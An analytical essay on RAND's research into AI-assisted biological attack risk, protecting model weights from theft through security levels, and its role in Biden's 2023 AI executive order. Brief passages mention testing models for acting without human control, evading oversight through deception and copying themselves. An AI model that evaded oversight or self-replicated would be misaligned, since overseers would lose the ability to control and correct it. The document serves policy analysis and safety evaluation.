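The study covered only the planning of an attack. Citing the computer scientist Andrew Ng, the researchers compared this to planning to win an Olympic medal, which is far from winning one. They did not test models without safeguards. They also noted that biological attacks are rare. Terrorists used a biological weapon in 36 of the 209,706 attacks recorded over 50 years, about 0.02 percent (the report mistakenly prints 0.0001 percent), and at least half of the 36 killed nobody.

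Matthew Walsh (2024) raised other objections in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He noted that because RAND did not name the two models, nobody could check whether different models gave different answers or which of their features mattered. He also thought the scores hid useful information, since two plans can fail for different reasons.

OpenAI had run a similar experiment in which people worked alone on one scenario, and it reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other tools, such as an internet search. Critics objected that OpenAI had applied a statistical correction that made a significant result harder to reach, and that GPT-4 would otherwise have counted as possibly helpful. The evidence in early 2024 was therefore weaker than the headlines suggested, and OpenAI's results, at least, leaned slightly towards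 some effect.

### Whether the leaders steered the answer

A month before RAND published the results, members of the House Science Committee questioned the quality of its research. Mouton and colleagues quoted the committee's call for "quantitative metrics" when they stated their aims.

Their study is good evidence against the simplest charge, that RAND's leaders dictate conclusions. Matheny had encouraged the work, Alstott had supervised it and Jim Mitre, the head of GER, had reviewed it. All three worried about AI, but RAND still published a result that sceptics could use. The researchers noted that their observations resembled those of Deborah Raji, the Berkeley critic of Open Philanthropy's influence, who had said people could find such information on Google. The design also left little room to steer the result, because teams were given LLMs at random and only two of the eight judges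 worked for RAND.

RAND's publicity is more awkward. In October 2023 the researchers published an interim report on their method, with examples of troubling answers from chatbots. RAND's newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), said that LLMs could produce output that might assist an attacker, but that it was unclear whether this went beyond what was already online. Some of the teams' chats date from late September, so the judges had probably not scored the plans yet. The public saw the alarming examples three months before the comparison that put them in context, and 13 days before President Biden signed an executive order that addressed this risk.

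In January RAND erred the other way. Its newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) announced that existing LLMs "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". But Mouton and colleagues had written that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh also thought RAND had worded its conclusion too strongly. Matheny would hardly have let RAND exaggerate the reassuring result if he had been managing the message to frighten people.

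Still, the finding did RAND's leaders little harm. DailyAI reported Mouton's warning that later models might be able to do what these could not, and the report recommended larger and more frequent tests, which RAND was well placed to run. Publishing a finding that made the whole programme unnecessary would have been a harder test of the leaders' independence, but no study of this size could have produced one.

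### Canary

In October 2024 the Audacious Project, one of GER's donors, raised about $38 million for more tests through Canary, RAND's joint project with the AI-testing nonprofit METR. About $17 million was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). If RAND got the rest, its share was about $21 million, nearly half the total of Open Philanthropy's announced gifts to RAND.

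Canary's researchers look for dangerous abilities in AI models, including helping with biological attacks and cyberattacks and acting without human control. By the time of the grant, they had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024).

The project addresses a problem Walsh had raised. Companies can test their own unreleased models, but readers will suspect a conflict of interest. A nonprofit like RAND has no such conflict but often has no access to the models. On RAND's *Canary* page, Matheny calls the project RAND's first to assess advanced AI systems still in development. But the testers depend on the companies for access, which could make them cautious about publishing bad news.

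The grant shows that one negative result mattered little to the funders. Donors who expected models to improve had no reason to stop funding tests because the summer 2023 models did poorly on them.

### The more alarming papers of 2024 and 2025

Most of RAND's later publications on AI and biology expressed more concern. In 2024 two of its researchers, Sarah Gebauer and Greg McKelvey, joined three others in writing a comment in *Nature*, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*. A RAND report of August 2025 on offence and defence in biology concluded that the attacker has the advantage, according to the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. Matheny had long made the same argument.

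Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They built a program to grade models' answers about common laboratory procedures, which would make frequent testing much cheaper. The models' answers were relevant, but the researchers said they needed a stricter check of the program's accuracy before drawing firm conclusions.

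The boldest paper was *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, which Roger Brent and McKelvey (2025) first released in June 2025. It is more alarming than the 2024 study, though it doesn't contradict that study's data. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety tests underestimate the danger because the testers assume that making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemistry to make a bomb in 2011 despite having no formal training. They also point out that scientists have written down how they construct viruses, and argue that if words can convey most of what matters, a chatbot can convey it too.

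RAND researchers questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory procedure for producing poliovirus and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that such models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

There are good objections to this:

- A bomb is not a virus, and one amateur who succeeded tells us little about how many tried and failed.
- Nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory.
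- Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group. Mouton's team asked how much a model adds to the internet, while they asked whether a model's answers are correct. A model could be correct about everything and add nothing for someone who can already find the same papers.
- They held the conversations themselves. Someone who can recognise a right answer will also ask better questions than a beginner.

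Their point about tacit knowledge survives these objections, since Mouton's study had not tested it either.

RAND's outlook on AI may have affected the conclusion of *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). RAND's randomised comparison had found no effect, and this paper then raised the alarm using a looser method. But different people wrote the two papers, and RAND lets its researchers disagree in public. The paper's tone also softened between versions. In June the writers feared that the window for better testing "may have already closed". In the final version, which RAND published on December 31, they say that broader measures may still be needed. If anyone at RAND influenced the changes, they pushed for moderation.

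Opinion outside RAND was moving in the same direction. In December 2024 *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) still made the sceptical case. It cited a US government commission on biotechnology, which had found in January 2024 that LLMs did not significantly raise the risk. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described growing evidence that AI lowers some barriers for both novices and experts, and large gains by AI models on tests of relevant knowledge since May 2024. AI's real effect remained unclear, partly because governments and companies keep the key evidence secret.

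Anthropic then turned on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Ho and Berg (2025) of the research group Epoch AI titled an article *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* RAND's papers were part of a wider shift, and the models had improved a great deal since the summer of 2023.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs helped beginners do biology. They published the results the following February as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. RAND did not run the trial, though one of the trial's two senior researchers works at METR, RAND's partner in Canary. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up.

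The 153 volunteers were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, they worked on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who checked the results did not know which group a sample came from.

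The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). These results show no sign that AI helped, but the numbers are so small that different results for one or two people could have reversed the order.

Other measures favoured AI. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would be a hindrance, to 2.62 times.

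The researchers planned the trial around success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Experts and superforecasters, like those in Matheny's IARPA tournament, predicted 12 and 27 percent. Both predictions were far too high. Success was so rare that, even if AI had doubled the odds, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time.

The results are mixed on the dispute over tacit knowledge. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a skill biologists usually learn from a mentor, so the hands-on work was easier than many experts had assumed. This supports Brent and McKelvey. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, ahead of any chatbot, which suggests that watching someone do a task teaches things that text does not. On one of the hardest tasks, the models often got details wrong and the novices could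 not tell. Those who used AI most did no better than the rest. A chatbot that is accurate when experts use it, as in the 2025 paper, can be unreliable for beginners.

A sceptic would consider a factor of 1.4 small, but someone who reasons as Matheny does would consider it large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an amateur causes an epidemic that kills 10 million people. That averages 10,000 deaths a year, and if AI made such an epidemic 1.4 times as likely, the average would rise by 4,000. The laboratory figure can't be applied this directly to real attackers, who would have to find their own equipment and materials and put all the steps together. But the example shows why people who start from the size of the catastrophe aren't reassured by a finding of no significant difference, and want to know how large an effect the study failed to rule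 out.

### Newer models

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warned against using their figures as a worst case. Results on computer-based tasks already look different from results in the lab. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, cites a 2026 study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. According to the review, people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and notice bad answers.

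The newest evidence from a developer is limited. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection had novices write plans for recreating a dangerous virus and scored the plans against 14 criteria. The trial was small, covered one virus and involved no laboratory work, and the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

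While RAND had compared LLMs with the internet, Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, a rival model, to find out how much extra risk Beam's release would add. That is a fair question for a company deciding whether to release a model, but the answers can mislead over a series of releases. If every new model gives 10 percent more help than the one before, no single release looks alarming, yet after ten releases the help has grown to 2.6 times its original level.

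RAND's biosecurity staff have moved on from chatbots to agents, AI programs that carry out tasks themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (June 2026) tested seven agents on specialised biological software, which until now has mainly been useful to experts. The agents managed the first steps, which the researchers say "could lower expertise barriers" for people who want to misuse the software. They recommend testing whether agents can also design things with it. Their claim is modest and does not depend on novices' laboratory skills. One of the researchers, Ella Guest, also co-wrote the 2024 study that produced RAND's most reassuring result.

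RAND also held a workshop in January 2026 with the organisation Helena on how to defend against AI-enabled biological threats. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo et al., 2026) describes the result as a varied set of measures, with early plans for who should carry them out. The participants assumed the threat was real. That assumption is reasonable for measures that would also help against natural epidemics, as Matheny argued in 2008 that disease surveillance would, but harder to justify for measures that only restrict AI.

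### Mirror life

RAND's work on mirror life has little to do with AI. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves: DNA is right-handed and proteins are left-handed. Scientists can make mirror-image versions of such molecules and might one day be able to make a whole bacterium from them, though nobody has done so yet. According to RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), immune systems, predators and most medicines are adapted to ordinary molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape them all and spread permanently through the natural world.

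In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria and called for safeguards, and several of them had earlier wanted to create such bacteria themselves, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie's researchers consider this a rare chance to stop a danger before it exists, because mirror bacteria, unlike early nuclear technology, seem to offer few benefits to give up.

RAND took up the subject in several parts of GER at once. In the full report on strategy, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the US government to start early on whatever takes longest, such as laws and treaties, and not to count on countermeasures. Nidhi Kalra, the lead author, runs the Pardee Center. Sella Nevo and Henry Willis of CAST helped write *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (2026), which advises governments to be open, choose their analogies carefully and prepare for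 objections. To inform RAND's policy work, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its forecasters how mirror life might come about, what stands in the way and how regulation would change the odds.

RAND is considering the security risks of mirror life years in advance, as Matheny wished someone had done with the DNA synthesiser. His staff did not discover the danger, but when scientists published their warning, RAND already had a biosecurity group, a forecasting platform and donors who fund work on such problems.

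## Protecting AI models from theft

One of the chatbots in RAND's biology study refused to answer many questions. An AI company can count on such refusals only while it controls the model. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model and can change it.

### What a thief gets

Customers of an AI company usually don't receive the model itself. They send questions to the company's computers, which run the model and return answers. The company can filter questions, keep records and close suspicious accounts. A thief who runs a copy on other computers avoids all of this. The copy will still refuse some requests at first, because the company trained it to, but the thief can retrain it, and the company can't recall it.

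Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than building one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), so a thief could generate a million words for under $7. The report gives the cost as about 0.65 cents per word, but its own figures imply about 0.65 cents per thousand words.

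Matheny estimated that a classified technology has at least a 10 percent chance of being stolen. If five companies each have a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) and each model independently runs a 10 percent risk, the chance that somebody steals at least one is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). Matheny was used to planning for theft, whereas companies mostly test how a model behaves under their own control. Most of a company's safeguards stop working once somebody steals its model.

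In March 2023, the press reported that a powerful language model from Meta had leaked online, making the danger visible even to people outside intelligence work.

### How RAND ranked the attackers

Matheny, Alstott, Nevo and two others wrote an interim report on protecting AI models from theft in 2023. Nevo and Alstott wrote the final study with four others, and gifts funded it. RAND announced the study on May 30, 2024, in its newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure*.

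The researchers interviewed 32 experts (the conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies and four had worked at such companies before. Six were national security officials, six were prominent information security specialists from industry, and two were experts on insider threats. The study went like this:

1. The researchers sorted attackers into five groups by skill, people, time, money and access.
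2. They listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, which range from stolen passwords to bribery and break-ins. Most have already happened somewhere.
3. Experts scored how likely one operation by each group was to succeed with each kind of attack against an ordinary technology company, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers took a rough average and ignored scores that known attacks contradicted.
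4. They defined a security level to match each group and assigned defences to the levels. A defence against a particular attack starts at the level of the weakest group that scored above 1.

For example, if an attack scores 1 for the three weakest groups, 3 for the fourth and 5 for the strongest, the defence against it starts at level 4. Eight of the 38 attacks are beyond the three weakest groups but within reach of states, so a company that worries only about criminals may overlook them.

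Each score covers a single attempt, but leading states can carry out more than 100 serious operations a year. If each had a 1 percent chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 100 succeeded would be 63 percent.

The experts agreed far more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Many of the national security experts said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counts of known attacks would therefore underestimate the danger, but readers also can't check the scores for states, where the study depended most on people from the intelligence world.

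The table shows what each level should withstand. Its limits on people, time and money come from the 2024 study, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Largest operation | Some of the added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software updates, multifactor authentication |
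| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million; employees have less money but more access | Tight control of access to the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
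| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Storage cut off from all outside networks, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Level 2 does not cover disloyal employees, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

The growing number of layers makes sense if they are independent. If an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past any one layer, two layers reduce the chance to 1 in 100, four to 1 in 10,000 and eight to 1 in 100 million. In practice layers are rarely that independent, because one corrupt administrator may be able to switch off several.

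RAND says that security levels 1 to 4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 out of reach, and thought nobody could yet defend an internet-connected model against the most capable states.

### What RAND recommended

RAND listed eight urgent steps for leading AI companies, and thought most of them were feasible within about a year:

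- Write a security plan that focuses on theft of the weights.
- Keep all copies on a few monitored systems.
- Let fewer people have access to the weights.
- Strengthen the software through which people use the model, so that they can't copy it.
- Set up programmes against insider threats.
- Use several layers of defence in case some fail.
- Hire outside red teams that imitate the relevant attackers.
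- Adopt confidential computing, which protects data even while a computer is processing it. RAND considered this the hardest of the eight.

RAND also advised companies to start on harder measures that might take about five years, such as isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building. These limits rely on a model's weights being far larger than its answers. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the connection carries at most 100 kilobytes a second. Copying them would take about 116 days, yet the connection could still carry around 16,000 words of answers a second. Some experts thought such limits were extremely useful and cost little, while others thought they wouldn't work and would seriously harm legitimate use. A company with many customers would need a higher limit, which would also let a thief copy the weights faster.

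### A frontier model under IARPA's questions

Suppose a company plans to train a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. The table applies Matheny's IARPA questions about theft to that model and matches them with RAND's recommendations.

| Question | Answer for this model | RAND's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| How soon could a rival state or a terrorist group use it? | Almost at once, if it has enough computing power | Plan for theft of the weights in particular |
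| Would we regret developing it if somebody stole it? | Possibly, unless similar models are already public | None; the company must judge |
| How might foreign intelligence services misread it? | They might take the secrecy as a sign of a weapons project | None |
| Can defences come first? | Partly, if work starts before training | Start early on isolated networks and special hardware |
| Can we make it harder to steal or copy? | Yes, because the file is large and few people need the whole of it | Fewer copies and authorised people, stronger software, insider programmes, more layers, confidential computing |
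| Who should play the enemy? | People who know how states attack | Outside red teams |

RAND's advice closely matches IARPA's questions on how to prevent theft, but it doesn't address whether to build the technology at all. RAND left that out on purpose, because it wanted to help companies protect whichever models they decide are worth protecting. IARPA's question about regret can lead an agency to cancel a project, whereas a company could follow all of RAND's advice and still build a model that everyone would regret if the defences failed.

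### Who adopted the levels

In 2023, AI companies began to publish safety policies that promised more security for more dangerous models. RAND found that none of these policies had yet set out concrete security measures, and it designed its levels to fit the policies and supply the missing measures.

At least one company then used the levels by name. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy, apparently Google DeepMind's, that calls for security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for some dangerous abilities. The policy says it follows RAND's goals and principles, not its list of measures. The review rightly calls the wording vague, since a company could claim to be at level 2 without doing everything RAND lists there. The policy recommends level 4 for a model that can automate AI research, but only if the whole industry adopts it, since one company's security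 achieves less if a thief can take a similar model from a competitor.

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on various security standards, including RAND's. Many specialists also use RAND's security levels as shared vocabulary. In *Security*, a talk on data centres published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most people had already read the RAND report.

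The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of over 50 participants, including AI company decision-makers, national security leaders and data centre operators, who are working on a standard for security level 5 (SL5). In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues released a first version of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and credited RAND with the term.

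Government adoption is less clear. In June 2026, *AI Integrity* urged NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write voluntary standards based on RAND's levels 3 and up, which suggests they had not done so. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has also called for guidelines on protecting weights, with a trial in a government facility.

### RAND's later work

Mitch and colleagues asked how the government could get companies to improve their security. They studied rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and described four options: binding federal standards, conditions for selling AI to the government, an industry certificate, and voluntary cooperation. Binding standards would give the most security and impose the highest costs. They did not recommend one option, because the choice depends on how dangerous a policymaker thinks AI will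 become. Gifts from Open Philanthropy helped pay for the study.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to "algorithmic insights", the methods that make AI cheaper or better. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of methods would need only an eighth of the computing power. Unlike stolen weights, which are useful at once, stolen methods help only a rival with the chips and engineers to use them, but they can improve every later model. Methods are also harder to protect, because someone can reveal them in conversation.

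Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues brought security advice to a wider audience in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (2026), which helps organisations find and reduce the main risks to their AI systems.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) says that level 5 centres for running trained models can be built today with proven technology. This seems to contradict the 2024 study, but the design avoids much of the problem by accepting few outside connections, fixed software and strict limits on who can enter. An ordinary chatbot company could hardly work under these restrictions, and RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

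Nevo has also argued for a national effort to reach level 5. In his essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he warns that AI models will make weaker attackers more dangerous. If so, a company could become less secure even if its defenses stayed the same, because attackers with small budgets could do what once took larger ones.

### Whether the secrecy is worth it

Strict secrecy slows research because researchers improve on each other's ideas. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, spread because Google's researchers published it in 2017. Protecting methods at security levels 4 and 5 could require limits on remote work, travel and conversation. RAND's experts also disagreed about access to a model's weights. Some insisted on limiting it to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

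Part of the reply is that the lower security levels are mostly good practice anyway, and that researchers can use a model through software that doesn't let them copy it. Such software protects weights better than ideas. Matheny told Statecraft that before each programme began, IARPA weighed the benefits of keeping it secret against the drawbacks. Most academics lack security clearances, so a secret programme might exclude the people best able to solve the problem. He had expected secrecy to be much better for some problems, but found that its benefits were small.

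Strict rules may also cost small firms the most. Mitch and colleagues say that such rules could keep these firms out of the market, or help competitors in China who face looser ones. They suggest matching the requirements to each firm's risk and capacity, which would spare many small firms, though not those with dangerous models.

They also argue against leaving security to the market, because companies in a race have an incentive to cut corners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theft of a model would cost the company $1 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $10 billion. Better security costs $300 million and lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The company won't buy it, because it would save the company only $100 million on average, but it would save society $1 billion. The argument depends on the size of the harm to others, which nobody has measured.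 Yann LeCun, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of societal threats from AI "preposterously ridiculous". If he is right, a company's interest in protecting its trade secrets may be enough to make it buy adequate security.

RAND's study covers only private models, as SecurityWeek pointed out. Developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to download, so protecting a particular copy is pointless. RAND says a developer's decision to publish should depend on whether the risks justify controlling access.

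Supporters of open models can object that this approach treats publishing a model as a danger that needs justifying, without weighing the benefits. Outsiders can inspect and adapt an open model, and small firms can build on it without paying to train their own. RAND says that a company choosing a security level should consider whether similar abilities are already available elsewhere. If open models are about a year behind the best private ones, theft gives a rival a year's lead at most, and level 5 may not be worth its cost. If a model can do something dangerous that no open model can, the same reasoning favours strict protection. Matheny isn't neutral, since he has urged caution about releasing code that no one can take back.

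### IARPA's influence or ordinary caution

The resemblance between RAND's advice and IARPA's questions is weak evidence of influence. Red teams, several layers of defence and limits on access are standard in computer security. The researchers drew on well-known frameworks from NIST and the nonprofit MITRE, and most of the people they interviewed came from industry. RAND also published a study of secret software flaws in 2017, five years before Matheny arrived. A good security team with no former intelligence officials would probably have recommended most of the same measures.

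The recommendations leave out Matheny's most distinctive question, about how foreign spies might misread a programme. If RAND had worked from IARPA's list, this question should have come up, especially since some of the recommended steps would make an AI company look more like a weapons laboratory.

Who did the work and which attackers they had in mind are better evidence of influence. Two of the five people who wrote the interim report, Matheny and Alstott, had worked at IARPA, and they took part while RAND was using gifts to study a question no client had asked. RAND also wrote that discussions of commercial companies often leave out top-priority operations by states. Two of the experts it thanks, Anne Neuberger and Chris Inglis, held senior cybersecurity posts in the White House while Matheny worked there, so his contacts may have helped with the interviews.

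RAND also thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its donor Open Philanthropy, along with Matheny and others, for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. The acknowledgment doesn't show that Karnofsky changed the conclusions. He, Matheny and the AI companies all had reasons to worry about stolen models, and any of them could have raised the subject without IARPA's list. Matheny's background probably helps explain why RAND started the project in 2023 and planned for attacks by states, while the measures mostly came from the security profession.

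## RAND's part in Biden's executive order on AI

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required AI companies to tell the government how they protected their models. A president can issue an executive order, which is an instruction to federal agencies, without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. RAND helped write the order, and published its final study on stolen models seven months after Biden signed it. RAND's staff, reporters and senators have disagreed about how much RAND contributed and whether it should have.

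### What companies had to report

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), as the order is titled, runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register and covers jobs, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy as well as safety. The dispute about RAND is mostly over section 4, on safety and security, in which Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". The act gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

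By the order's definition, such a model has learned from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (its weights) and works in many contexts. It must also be very good, or easy to make very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
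- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, for powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

The weapons and cyberattacks are misuse, and the deception is loss of control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. That makes sense if the concern is theft, since a thief can remove them.

Companies that were developing these models, or showed an intent to, had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights. They also had to hand over the results of their red-team tests. Until the federal standards institute, NIST, issued guidance on testing, these had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, influence events or copy itself. The companies didn't need permission to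 train or release a model, and the order set no pass mark for the tests.

The Commerce Department was to decide which models and computers the rule covered. Until it did, these limits applied:

| What had to be reported | Limit |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with very fast connections | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second |

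An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A cluster just large enough to be reported would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to do 10²⁶ operations, and 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to reach the biological limit. These times assume the cluster runs at its theoretical maximum speed, so real training would take longer.

Computing power is a convenient measure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training, when nobody can yet test the model. But a fixed limit goes out of date as training methods improve. If better methods continued to halve the computing needed every eight months, as they did from 2012 to 2023 by one estimate, then by October 2025 a company could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the computing, and would not have to report it. The order told the Commerce Department to keep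 updating the limits for reasons like this.

The biological limit is a thousand times lower than the general one. Models trained on genetic sequences are usually much smaller than chatbots but might still help someone design a pathogen. The lower limit fits awkwardly with the order's definition, because a specialised biological model hardly learns from broad data and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Somebody may have added the biological limit to a rule meant for chatbots.

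No account of RAND's role in the order mentions the separate limit for biological models. Jeff Alstott, the head of TASP, suggested the 10²⁶ figure to the Senate in September 2023 but gave no separate figure for biological models. RAND's involvement in setting the biological limit is plausible, because Matheny had long worried about artificial viruses and often discussed AI and biology together, but the evidence does not establish it.

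### What RAND admitted

Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told RAND employees that RAND had helped the White House draft it, according to audio of a staff meeting obtained by Politico's Brendan Bordelon. Bordelon reported this in December 2023, and Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited his article when repeating the claim in a September 2024 letter to Matheny. Matheny may have exaggerated RAND's influence to his own staff, but he is unlikely to have made the claim up, and RAND did not deny it.

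RAND disputed the extent of its help. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson told Politico that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4.

Both descriptions could be true, since a recommendation can take the form of a draft. The difference still matters because officials have to turn advice into a rule, which other offices can change along the way, but they can paste in finished legal wording. To settle the point, someone would have to compare RAND's drafts with the final text.

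Sella Nevo, who then directed RAND's Meselson Center for biosecurity and AI security, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that he and his centre were not directly involved in the order and had not known about it. Alstott worked in a different centre, so this doesn't contradict Politico's reporting. Nevo also said that his centre's work on securing model weights had not affected the order's security rules. Months before RAND's interim report came out, the White House had obtained voluntary promises from AI companies to secure their weights. RAND's research may therefore have had little influence on the rule that most resembles it.

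Nevo thought his centre might have indirectly influenced parts of the executive order that were not about security. He didn't say which parts, but the centre's subjects included screening DNA orders, which the executive order also covers.

Matheny's and Alstott's careers explain much of RAND's part in the order. They had worked together in the White House until 2022, so they knew the officials who handle these subjects and how the White House writes policy. Few other think tanks with ideas about AI had two former officials who had so recently left the offices concerned. Bordelon himself thought it fairly common for officials to move to a think tank and keep advising their old colleagues.

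Their careers explain less about why the White House wanted such an order at all. Leading researchers had called AI an extinction risk that May, the heads of AI companies were warning Congress about it, and by the summer the White House had secured promises from the companies. The White House would probably have issued some kind of order on AI without RAND, though perhaps with a weaker section on catastrophic risks.

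### Alstott's six recommendations

Alstott (2023) gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* on September 19, 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order. Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six". The table compares the recommendations with the order.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large training runs | Required reports on clusters. Told the Commerce Department to propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs and verify the identity of foreign account holders. Did not require security for clusters or checks on American customers | Partial |
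| Make developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Made developers above the same limit describe their protections, but set no minimum | Partial |
| Have independent assessors check these models before, during and after training, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Made companies report their own test results. Told NIST to write testing guidance and the Energy Department to build testing tools. Gave nobody the power to hold back a model | Weak |
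| Create a safe harbour where companies and agencies can share safety problems | Created an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, but no safe harbour for AI developers | None |
| Make sellers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | Ordered a screening framework for sellers, and told agencies that fund life science to make their grantees buy from sellers who follow it | Partial |
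| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs (DNA letters) | Covered by the same framework, with no length set | Partial |

The order adopted none of the six in full. It covered the subjects of five, usually in a milder form, and left out the safe harbour. Cruz was right that the two documents have a lot in common, but his wording suggests that Biden simply carried out RAND's programme.

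The order differed most from Alstott's proposals on safety reviews, where he had asked for the most. He wanted reviews like those the Federal Aviation Administration conducts for rocket launches, which allow the government to stop a launch. Under the order, a company could have reported alarming test results and released the model the next day. The White House may have doubted that a president could set up a review system like the FAA's without Congress. If RAND did draft much of section 4, either it left out its boldest proposal or somebody else removed it.

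The order was also looser than Alstott about which computing clusters should be reported. His example was a cluster with more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of the best chips of 2023, depending on which kind of operation one counts.

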